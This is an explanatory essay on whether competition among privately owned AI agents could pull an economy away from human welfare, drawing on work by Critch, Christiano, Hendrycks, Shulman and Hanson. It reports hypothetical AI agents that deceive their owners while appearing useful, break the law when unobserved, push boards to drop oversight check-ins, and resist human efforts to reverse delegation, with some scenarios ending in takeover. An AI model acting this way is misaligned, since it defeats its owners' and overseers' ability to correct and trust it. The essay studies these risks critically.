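# Competing privately owned AI agents and whether their goals drift from human welfare

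## What the question is and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, pricing or negotiating, with little human input. Its owner, whom economists call the "principal", is the person or firm it acts for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, describes the industry's growing effort to build agents that can take a very loose instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and make the plans and deals needed to carry it out.

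If many people and firms own such agents, the agents will compete for customers, money and computing power. The question is whether their economy could come to serve ends unrelated to human welfare without anyone intending it, and whether market competition would cause or prevent this. "Divergence" is a short name for that state. The economy would have diverged if most of what the agents make and trade had stopped mattering to anyone's life, even if no agent was hostile to people.

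### Why obedience does not settle the matter

Research on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people want them to have, has mostly studied whether an individual system does what its maker or user wants. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, and socially aligned if what it does fits the welfare of everyone it affects. A loyal agent is one that is directly aligned, whether or not it is socially aligned.

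One of their examples shows that the two kinds of failure may involve the same software and the same harm. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model succeeds, and political polarisation rises sharply. If this dismays Mark, the model has failed to do what he wanted, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he sees the polarisation and carries on, the model is doing what he wants and the failure is social.

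Polarisation here is a spillover (economists say "externality"), a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Spillovers make up the gap between loyalty and social alignment, but not every loss to an outsider counts against an agent. Korinek and Balwit imagine two large corporations whose AI systems compete. When one improves its system, it harms the other by taking its customers. Most societies accept that harm as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law. Someone therefore has to judge which losses a society is willing to accept, and people disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method can combine many people's rankings into one consistent social ranking unless a single person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. That is probably enough to condemn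 full divergence, since almost everyone would rank an economy that no longer feeds or houses people near the bottom. It helps less in milder cases, where some people gain and others lose.

### An example with two firms

Economists have a good reason to expect competition to serve people. According to the first welfare theorem, when a competitive market is in equilibrium, no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But the theorem assumes, among other things, that there are no unpriced spillovers, and its conclusion can fail when there are.

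Two firms sell the same product. Each has a loyal AI agent that picks the production process and sets the price. A clean process costs 10 per unit, while a dirty one costs 8 but does 5 worth of harm per unit to outsiders, for example by polluting a downstream town's water. Customers buy whichever product is cheaper.

At first both firms use the clean process and the price is 10, because an agent that charged more would lose its customers to the other. Then one agent switches to the dirty process and charges 9.90. It takes the whole market and earns 1.90 on every unit. The second agent would sell nothing if it stayed clean, so it switches too and undercuts the first. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 8, below which they would sell at a loss.

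| | Price | Owner's profit per unit | Harm to outsiders per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms clean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One firm dirty | 9.90 | 1.90 (dirty firm only) | 5 |
| Both firms dirty | 8 | 0 | 5 |

Customers end up 2 better off per unit and outsiders 5 worse off, while the owners, whom the agents were serving, are back where they started. People as a whole lose 3 per unit, even though neither agent disobeyed anyone.

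The size of the harm did not affect any of these steps, so the agents would have made the same choices if it had been 1 or 500. If it had been 1, the switch would have left people better off by 1 on balance. Korinek and Balwit's standard for social alignment weighs harms against benefits in the same way. Decisions should take spillovers into account, but some spillovers are worth bearing.

One conscientious owner doesn't help much either. If she tells her agent to use only the clean process, her firm sells nothing at 10, her rival supplies the whole market from the dirty process, and the town's water is as polluted as before. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a reference page on how competition among AI systems might endanger humanity, makes this point with the example of a company that pays for a safer pesticide and may lose its business to one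 that doesn't.

Human managers have faced this problem for as long as there have been factories, but AI Impacts suggests two ways AI agents could change it. First, firms could use AI to search for pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace to the seller. Second, shoppers today compare prices only loosely, which leaves companies some room to treat their workers better than they have to. Agents that compare every price could remove that room while saving the buyer quite little.

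The same change could also benefit people. *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026) reproduces notes by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Collison expects personal agents to reward firms that make better products, much as if every shopper spent ten hours researching each purchase. That would be good for buyers, but the town downstream would benefit only if buyers told their agents to treat dirty water as a defect. AI Impacts also lists objections to its own argument. Advanced AI might ease some destructive contests, and even if it made them worse overall, it isn't obvious that the damage would reach a scale that threatens humanity. The two-firm example supports that caution, since it ends with a polluted town and firms that still make something people want.

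### Three routes to divergence

Three mechanisms could move an economy further than that. They are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

**Agents that disobey their owners** present a new form of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when they know more than you and want something different. Korinek and Balwit find that the problem can arise because owners don't know what they want, because they fail to convey it, or because the agent acts badly on wishes they conveyed correctly. Hadfield and Koh compare conveying what you want to writing a contract. No contract covers every case, and neither does any set of rewards a developer uses in training, so even when an agent is clearly optimising for something, its owner can't be sure what that is.

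When individual agents disobey their owners, the overall effect may be small. Hadfield and Koh consider shopping agents that misread their owners' tastes. In a large market, these errors cancel out if they are independent and lean in no particular direction, so prices still reflect what people want. If many agents lean the same way, for instance towards one marketplace, the errors accumulate and prices drift away from what people want. Producers who follow those prices then make the wrong things.

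**Loyal agents can have a harmful joint effect.** The two-firm example is one case. Another is tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. Better training would not help, because the agents already do what their owners ask.

**Selection.** Agents that win more customers, money or computing power become more common, so the mix of agents can change even if no individual agent changes its behaviour. Suppose ten firms make the product in the example, and only the tenth firm's agent is willing to use the dirty process. That firm takes the market. The other nine either close or replace their agents with copies of the tenth's, and eventually every agent in the industry uses the dirty process, although nobody set out to produce such agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, names selection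 pressure as one of seven risk factors that arise when many agents interact. According to the report, most of the dynamics it describes had not yet appeared.

The most extreme example of divergence also comes from selection. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than ordinary ones, and the market can't perfectly distinguish the two. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. How far this result applies to real markets depends on how closely they match the model's assumptions.

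### What would make divergence hard to reverse

People tolerate many bad market outcomes for a while and then correct them. In the example, the townspeople could sue or vote for a ban, customers who learned about the water could stop buying, and workers could refuse to run the dirty process. These actions work because the firms need customers' money, labour and legal permission to operate, all of which people control. People have leverage over AI systems when they can likewise withhold something the systems need, or penalise them.

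People's leverage over automated firms could shrink. A firm whose agents do all the work has no staff who might strike. One that sells mainly to other automated firms, as in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario, has little to fear from a consumer boycott. Governments might keep the legal power to intervene but find it hard to use if they came to rely on these firms for tax revenue or essential supplies. Losing leverage would leave people unable to correct mistakes they could otherwise have put right. It isn't a fourth route to divergence, since an economy could serve people well even if they had no leverage over it.

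### How far competing agents have spread by late 2026

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Hadfield and Koh describe it as able to use a web browser the way a person does. Meta launched Muse, an agent aimed at everyone, on 8 September 2026. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), presents it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports company figures from six weeks later showing that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and a quarter of them used it daily. The most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, the same month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user opens to them.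 Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to those paying $20, and to Europe. OpenAI had said it would not release Dots more widely until they needed less computing power, so the computing power an agent needs already affects how widely it spreads.

These agents compete in the same shops. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers merchants whose online orders the company vets. In the week of 23–29 November, Muse placed 53% of agents' orders at these merchants, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Over the long Black Friday weekend, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Growth that large usually means a tiny starting point, and agents still spend little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Stripe recorded $20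 million in agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier came to $40 billion. Lack of trust may be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

Two details matter for the routes to divergence. A single product places half of all agent orders on Forter's network, so millions of shoppers would share any bias in that product, and the bias would not cancel out in the way Hadfield and Koh's benign case requires. And Muse is free to most users because Meta plans to charge sellers a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. The shopper is the owner in the sense that Muse acts on the shopper's behalf, but the seller pays. Collison acknowledges that much of his optimism rests on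 the assumption that personal agents will be on the consumer's side.

Firms have been delegating narrower decisions for longer. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already set many prices on digital platforms, and the Cooperative AI Foundation reported in early 2025 that groups of agents were trading million-dollar assets, though such uses were still fairly rare. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, released in May 2025, carry out multi-step software tasks. Business agents that deal directly with consumers' agents are at an earlier stage. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a common standard for these dealings, and its finance chief expects businesses to adopt it unevenly, since many are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers. For now, most consumers' agents use the web pages that shops built for people. Agents placed 80% of their orders on Forter's network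 through such pages in the week of 23 November, up from 15% in the week of 7 September, before Forter first detected Muse there.

### Three answers

There are three main views on whether competition will pull AI agents away from human welfare. One is that it will, because firms that put effort into serving people's interests lose ground to firms that don't. Another is that competition will keep serving people as long as agents are loyal and people keep their property, because the agents will then work for human owners and spend on what those owners want. The third is that competition has no fixed tendency either way, and whether it serves people depends on the laws and institutions around the market.

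## The case that competition drives AI agents away from human welfare

The view that competition will pull AI agents away from human welfare rests on an argument that predates them. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) asked why societies get stuck with arrangements that everyone in them hates. He called whatever keeps such arrangements going Moloch, after an ancient god of child sacrifice. He argued that when rivals compete for one thing, such as profit or votes, one of them eventually finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else that people value. The others then have to do the same, just as the second firm in the pollution example had to adopt the dirty process after the first did.

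One reason the essay gives for why so much of what people value has survived competition is that firms usually have to please people to make money. Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation competing to survive against other plantations. It can't let the coffee get too bad, because Americans would stop buying it, and it can't pay too little, because the pickers would leave. These protections last only as long as the plantation has to please people to make money. If it discovers a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill, it will use it. If someone invents a machine that picks coffee more cheaply, competition no longer gives the plantation any reason to care how the pickers live.

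Alexander also says that spare resources, physical limits and coordination, such as laws and social norms, hold competition back. He expects technology to weaken the first two. He thinks technology could make coordination easier, but that coordination would be useless against AI far more powerful than people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one of Alexander's sources, has a chapter on "multipolar" futures, in which many parties have advanced AI and none controls the rest. As an extreme case, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technical marvels but with no conscious beings to enjoy them, "a Disneyland with no children".

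### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how an economy might reach something like that point. He tells the story several times with different details.

In the first version, technology companies build "management assistants", software that analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can direct their staff for them and even settle disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry because firms that don't adopt it fall behind.

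The most automated firms negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading heavily with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and the group no longer needs anything from other companies. One of these firms develops an automated software engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines do all the work at most of these firms, and the former staff have left with generous severance pay.

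People live well at this stage because the web sells them many goods very cheaply, but oversight is failing. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Courts can't help much either, because competition law judges companies mainly by their effect on consumers, who are doing very well. Even the firms' board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

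Eventually everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing something other than human welfare. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer need to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

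People get richer for much of this scenario, which makes it hard to test from outside, because years of cheap and plentiful goods would fit equally well with the view that competition serves people. A better test would be whether most of the automated firms' sales still lead to something a person buys. If they do, the firms are not yet trading only among themselves.

### A pressure that doesn't depend on who takes part

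Critch calls what drives the story a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, takes it to mean that the causes of an outcome often lie more in whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators than in the choices of any particular firm.

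The other versions of the story illustrate this, and all of them end with human extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to avoid falling behind, and governments demand detailed reports from the web's firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract those firms and their economies boom, while stricter countries must follow or lose significance. In a much faster version, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency are covering the Earth with factories within about a year.

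If the process is robust, making one company's agents safe, or shutting that company down, won't stop it, just as one conscientious owner couldn't save the town's water. Critch points out that persuading a whole group not to go to a restaurant can be easier than holding back one member. So he wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure and designing ways for firms to cooperate more. He also wants individual agents to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, and considers both kinds of work arguably necessary. He doesn't think every such process is harmful, and he endorses a proposal to have private providers of regulation compete, which would use the same kind of pressure to benefit the public.

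Still, several stories by one author with the same ending can't establish that competitive pressure would persist when people push back; they can only illustrate it. Critch himself cites research finding that industries have raced to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom, and that competition will probably play out differently across industries.

### How a firm drifts when no agent rebels

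The story also doesn't account for the people who own these companies. An agent that worked for its owners would presumably pay them and tell them what was going on. Readers raised this objection soon after Critch published the story, and his reply in the comments contains more of the argument than the story itself.

Suppose an automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which reviews and corrects its decisions. The meetings keep those decisions close to what the directors want, but they also slow the company down. When rivals drop their meetings and start closing deals faster, the directors tell their chief executive to stop waiting for approval, even if it warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well. The rivals' directors have had the same conversation. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose deals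 to the others.

A hypothetical example shows when this would happen. Two firms split a profit of 100 equally if both boards hold check-ins or if neither does. If only one board drops them, its firm moves faster and takes 20 of the other's profit. Check-ins also lead to better decisions, which are worth 10 to the owners of a firm that holds them. Each firm's owners therefore get 60 while both boards hold check-ins. If one board stops, its owners get 70 and the other firm's owners get 40. The second board then stops too, and each firm's owners end up with 50.

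Here the loss falls on the owners, whereas in the pollution example it fell on a town that had no part in the deal. Competition can therefore weaken an agent's tie to the people it works for as well as harm outsiders. But if speed had gained a firm only 5, a board that stopped meeting while the other continued would have got 55 instead of 60, so both would have kept meeting. The mechanism works only if a firm gains more from speed than oversight is worth to it, and Critch gave no estimate of either.

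Critch does explain why small losses might matter. He treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned". If each of a million steps preserved 99.99% of the remaining alignment, the fraction left at the end would have more than forty zeros before its first nonzero digit. That calculation assumes that the losses compound and nobody repairs them. About 90% would still be left after the first thousand steps, and a board that noticed the losses then would have ample opportunity to correct them.

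Critch expects the boards to fail if they try to agree to bring the meetings back, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. He also thinks firms will find it easier to agree on simple goals, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. Over time, he argues, organisations that use their resources only to acquire more will tend to beat organisations that want something else. In the same discussion, he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology in this way until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. These estimates are his own judgements from 2021 and did not come from a model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, his main critic in the discussion, replied that an agent that keeps its board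 happy while drifting from what the board really wants is simply misaligned.

### Competing on what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) had described a related kind of drift two years earlier, which suggests why holding the meetings might not be enough. Someone can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. That method can't be used to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano argues that machine learning, a very powerful form of trial and error, will make people better at both kinds of task, but much better at those with results they can measure soon.

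Reported crime can fall without crime itself falling, and people can become wealthier on paper without gaining real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each case. When they use AI to improve their figures, the improvements at first reflect real gains. Christiano expects that the easiest way to improve the figures further will eventually be to break their connection with what people wanted.

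| | What the institution can measure | What eventually improves the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, stealing |
| Investors who want to change the world | Signs that their money had an effect | Advisers who convince them that it did |
| Police | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Hiding failures and silencing complaints |
| Legislatures | Whether laws seem to solve problems | Stories that stop people from seeing the problems |

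The investors are in the same position as a board whose chief executive reports to it every morning. They see excellent figures but have no independent way to tell what lies behind them.

People do fix bad measures, and Christiano expects them to keep doing so for a while. They notice the manipulation, choose a better measure and ban the worst abuses. As the economy grows more complex, though, the abuses become too hard for people to find unaided. They hand that job to AI as well, and that AI has its own measure of success. Competition between countries makes the problem worse. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and it also looks less prosperous, one of the outcomes the whole system has learned to avoid. There would be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Educated people would reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims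 were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to go back. Once they had delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from trying. Almost all the workers in the economy would be machines opposed to going back.

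This is a slower and less violent failure than Critch's. In the comments under his essay, Christiano wrote that developers in this scenario could probably build systems that avoid killing people. Videos of what the systems were doing would look fine, and the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. He also thought this period might be short, perhaps about a year, before something more drastic followed.

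Christiano doesn't think any of this is the most likely future. The essay describes what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want, and he wrote in the same comments that his median expectation was that people would solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. *What failure looks like* therefore supports this view mainly by giving a reason to doubt that owners could tell whether their agents were loyal, not by forecasting that competition will defeat loyal agents.

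### Variation, inheritance and success

Critch and Christiano describe people who make understandable choices under pressure. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that the outcome may not depend much on those choices. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, which are enough for natural selection to operate on anything, living or not.

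The first condition is variation. Firms will give agents different goals and limits, and a less scrupulous firm might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The second condition is inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention. It doesn't require anything like biological reproduction, because developers build new agents by copying, adjusting or imitating earlier ones, so each generation resembles the last. The third condition is that some variants spread faster than others. This will happen because firms adopt whichever agents work best and copy their rivals' successes.

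Few people would dispute that AI agents meet these conditions, as most commercial products do. It is harder to show that selection leads to what Hendrycks calls selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent or its copies spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. He gives several reasons to expect this. An agent that may break the law when nobody is looking has all the options of a law-abiding agent and more, so it will sometimes win where the other loses. An agent embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that isn't, so after a few years more of the embedded kind will be running. Users reward agents that seem useful, but an agent that knows more than its user can seem useful without being so.

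Selection also acts faster on AI than on people, because developers can produce a new generation of AI in far less time than it takes to raise a child. If AI systems come to design their successors, people will lose much of their influence over what those successors are like. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic agents, selfish ones will outcompete them, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

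His argument depends heavily on a broad definition of selfishness, under which an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish. A tractor would also count, though tractors have mostly been good for people. Showing that selection favours selfishness in this sense falls well short of showing that it favours agents that would let people starve.

His examples are also mixed. To show that selection works outside biology, Hendrycks describes how Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had become slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites. But users did the selecting, so they got a better browser. His chess example supports him more. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by following rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand, which developers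 accepted because they were competing over performance. So competition has already led developers to give up some features that made AI safer, although this doesn't show that the winning systems were worse for their users.

Hendrycks calls his detailed scenario speculative and acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could stop the process. He argues that the mechanisms by which animals evolved to cooperate are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.

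### What has to be true

Critch, Christiano and Hendrycks rely on different assumptions. The case for drift requires the first of the seven assumptions below and at least some of the next four. The case for full divergence also requires the last two, because an economy that drifts could still feed and house people.

1. Serving people costs a firm something that its rivals can save, and the saving is large enough to change which firms win. If the cost were tiny, firms that cared about people would lose ground so slowly that there would be plenty of time to respond.
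2. The traits that help agents win at people's expense pass from one generation of agents to the next, and customers, owners and regulators don't weed them out. Hendrycks's argument depends on this most heavily.
3. Supervising agents slows a firm down by more than the supervision is worth to its owners. Critch's account of the boards fails if AI makes good supervision fast and cheap.
4. People can't tell an agent that serves them from one that only appears to, even with other AI systems to help them check. Christiano's account needs this.
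5. Firms and governments that see the problem can't agree to stop, and those that stop alone fall behind.
6. The proceeds of automated production stop reaching people, even though people still own the firms on paper. Critch's story has this happening without explaining how owners who keep their legal rights come to lose the benefit of them.
7. By the time most people object, they have lost their leverage over the automated firms.

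## The case that loyal agents and property rights keep competition serving people

In Critch's story, people run out of water and air while they still own the automated firms on paper. Defenders of the second view of competition find this odd. They accept that rival firms will hand nearly all their work to AI agents, and that the agents will reinvest most of what they earn, but they don't see why the owners should lose anything as a result. Christiano made this case in a long exchange with Critch in the comments under the story. His own essay about drift had described agents whose loyalty nobody could check, but here he asked what would happen if the agents were loyal.

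### Who gets the proceeds

Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, and that in the limit the machines will invest as efficiently as possible. But that describes only what firms do while they are growing, not who eventually uses the wealth or for what. People already work and invest under competitive pressure, and he thought most of what they make still turns into things that somebody wants. He couldn't see why replacing them with loyal agents would change this.

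Suppose one automated steel company has an agent that tries to make as much steel as possible, and another has an agent that works for its shareholders. An outsider might not be able to tell them apart for years. Both would get rid of their staff, join the production web and put their earnings into new furnaces, because that also makes shareholders rich. But when the shareholders ask for some of the money, the loyal agent would pay a dividend and the other would give a reason for keeping the money in the company.

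Christiano asked Critch at which decision a loyal agent's firm stops benefiting its owners. The agents might no longer be loyal by then, because loyal chief executives have handed their work to disloyal ones. Or they might still want to help, but lose ground to competitors with every helpful act and so help less and less. In that case, he asked what would stop them from competing as hard as anyone else and letting the owners decide how to use the winnings.

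He was also puzzled by the ending, in which the web is still building factories and supplying electricity when drinking water and oxygen run out. Agents working for people would put at least as much effort into securing water. They would also profit from it, since owners dying of thirst would spend everything they had on water.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, concluded that ordinary misalignment is enough to explain the story's result, because the agents don't do what their own users and owners want. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, agreed. In his view, competition matters mainly because it tempts firms to give too much freedom to agents that were never loyal enough.

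### Why loyal agents would raise the alarm

A loyal agent would also tell its owners bad news. Christiano asked why the automated chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. Another participant added that it could then propose a deal to the other companies, many of whose agents would have reached the same conclusion. Kosoy thought that even agents that were poor at cooperating could work on getting better at it, and would have a reason to if there was a small chance that the others were doing the same. Personal agents might also help by making agreements easier to find, negotiate and enforce, as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes.

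Shulman applied the argument to governments. A few of them have legal authority over the leading AI companies and the force to enforce it, and they have regulated firms and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, their leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman expected them to treat this more like nuclear war, which the great powers have so far avoided, than like climate change. They would be few enough to strike a bargain and far enough ahead of everyone else to be able to slow down. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries catch up with the great powers before those powers acted.

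This argument assumes that loyal agents are also good forecasters. One commenter described military systems that sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, misjudge the danger, and start a war nobody wanted. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to predict the risk. The commenter was less sure that leaders would check whether the systems could do so before giving them that authority.

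### How loyal is loyal enough

Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees, and that his boards lose it gradually. Another commenter used a simple model to show how nearly loyal agents could do great harm together. In the model, two powerful systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each has learned to play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless fight for resources, the two systems could make the Earth uninhabitable. The same commenter doubted that advanced systems would stay so bad at bargaining, because systems that get into ruinous fights tend to end up with fewer resources.

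Christiano was willing to treat loyalty as a matter of degree, but he considered the agents in the story very disloyal because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. He argued that someone who takes your belongings and gives them back only when you check every day is more than slightly disloyal.

One reader suggested that the two may have had different check-ins in mind. If a few people can correct an agent in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description fits. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort it took to train, the agent was badly misaligned from the start. Nobody in the discussion had figures for this, though developers could measure it.

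### When bargaining fails

Christiano conceded that loyalty doesn't make an agent a good negotiator, and Critch based much of his case on this point. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency forms inside one of them, automates companies faster than anyone else, and gradually dominates that culture. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders or bring in regulators, but the steps add up, and the other culture copies the group to keep pace. By the end, the efficiency-minded groups in both cultures are cooperating with each other, and the cultures have lost control.

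Christiano asked why this group would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as heavily. He also doubted that the groups would help each other across borders. If the United States and China both have firms that make widgets, an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for it, and charging would also serve the United States best. So selection for profit doesn't produce an alliance of widget makers against everybody else. Critch replied that two highly automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms run by people already make such deals, and the deals take nothing from either firm's shareholders.

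Critch never identified a decision in which a loyal agent withholds the proceeds from its owners, and Christiano's argument is stronger on that point. Critch is more convincing about losses that no single decision causes, which occur when every board knowingly gives up a little control because the others have.

The argument also has a gap that neither of them dwelt on. Another commenter pointed out that companies generally aim to raise the value of their shares, which can differ from benefiting the people who hold them. If a woman owns shares in a company that makes money by poisoning the place where she lives, an agent loyal only to her portfolio would count the rise in her shares as a success, even though her life got worse.

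### What it costs to care about people

Even if loyal agents pay their owners, owners who spend money on living well might fall behind owners who don't. Shulman addressed this worry earlier with an extreme case, a race between two civilisations to settle the universe. One wants to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the other, which he called the Locusts, wants only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts seem bound to win because they devote no resources to happiness.

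Shulman answered that the first civilisation can send out the same kind of probes at nearly the same speed, and wait to build good lives until there is nothing left to race for. The only addition its probes need is an instruction to do so. He guessed that this might slow them by a trillionth, so that they would cover 9,999,999,999.99 light-years while the Locusts covered 10 billion. The handicap can't compound forever, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. Computers can also check copies of the instruction against one another, so it is unlikely to mutate on the way.

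People on Earth need to eat during the competition, so the economic version of the argument has to allow for some spending now. Suppose capital in an automated economy earns 30% a year, and compare three owners who each start with 100.

| Share of the return reinvested | Growth per year | Wealth after 20 years | Wealth relative to the owner who reinvests everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | about 19,000 | 100% |
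| 99% | 29.7% | about 18,100 | about 95% |
| 50% | 15% | about 1,600 | about 9% |

After 20 years, the owner who spends 1% of her return has lost almost no ground. The one who spends half is sixteen times richer than when he started, but has lost more than nine-tenths of his relative position. He is still very well off if wealth buys only goods, but if it also buys armies or influence over the law, he has reason to worry about wealthier owners.

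Christiano roughly estimated that if the average owner saves 99% and you save 95%, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. With the 30% return used here, your share falls by closer to 30%, so his estimate made his own argument look weaker than it needed to.

The cost is smaller still if people's needs don't grow with their wealth. Suppose an owner who starts with 100 earns a return of 30 in the first year and needs 3 a year to live on. After 20 years she has about 90% as much as a rival who spends nothing, and that percentage hardly changes afterward because 3 is soon a trivial part of her income. But someone who starts with 5 has the same needs and a first-year return of only 1.5. He has to sell capital to eat, and he runs out in the third year.

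That is a serious limit on the argument, which protects people only if they own enough. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. They argue that extra capital now raises wages by making workers more valuable, which restrains the inequality caused by saving, and that full automation would end this effect. Without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would then end up with the people who were richest when the change came, or their heirs, and especially those who saved the most. Christiano noted that taxes usually move much more money from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example, which helps the man with 5 as long as someone still collects them.

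Critch accepted that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run. He thought the danger lay earlier, when a ruthless group could use a modest lead to take over. Shulman argued only that patient owners can copy whatever their rivals do, which doesn't rule this out. His claim is known as the strategy-stealing assumption, and Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* lists ways it might fail. Decent agents may refuse to lie or steal, have frail human bodies to protect, or need to spend resources on keeping their successors' values from changing.

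Carlsmith also explains why rivals like the Locusts are a harder problem than Critch's boards. All the boards would prefer to slow down, so they would like to make a deal to do so if they could trust one another. A rival that values growth for its own sake gains nothing from such a deal.

Nobody has measured these handicaps. If they are about 1% of returns, as in the table, people would have decades to respond, but if they are closer to 50%, perhaps only a few years. Christiano thought competition was more likely to do harm through war and insecure property, because owners typically lose far more to seizure in war than they do by saving slightly less.

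### Law rather than shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks secure property would be enough even if AI systems didn't share human values. *Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson, 2009) responded to a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important for future robots to have the right values. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they had to move to another country. They would choose it by whether they could sell their skills there, buy what they liked cheaply and live without much fear of robbery, rather than by how its people answer surveys about values.

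Hanson argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice becomes more like deciding where to retire. Retired people have little work to offer, so they most need the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in the new world, if not a central one. He also saw a danger that large numbers of newcomers might vote to overturn the law, or that very unhappy ones might revolt.

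Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, addresses the fear that richer robots will outbid people for everything. When cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep, and they had no savings to live on. Hanson thinks that modest savings today could support many human descendants if property stays secure, even if they never again get the best sea views. He worries more about war and theft, and recommends that people and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both.

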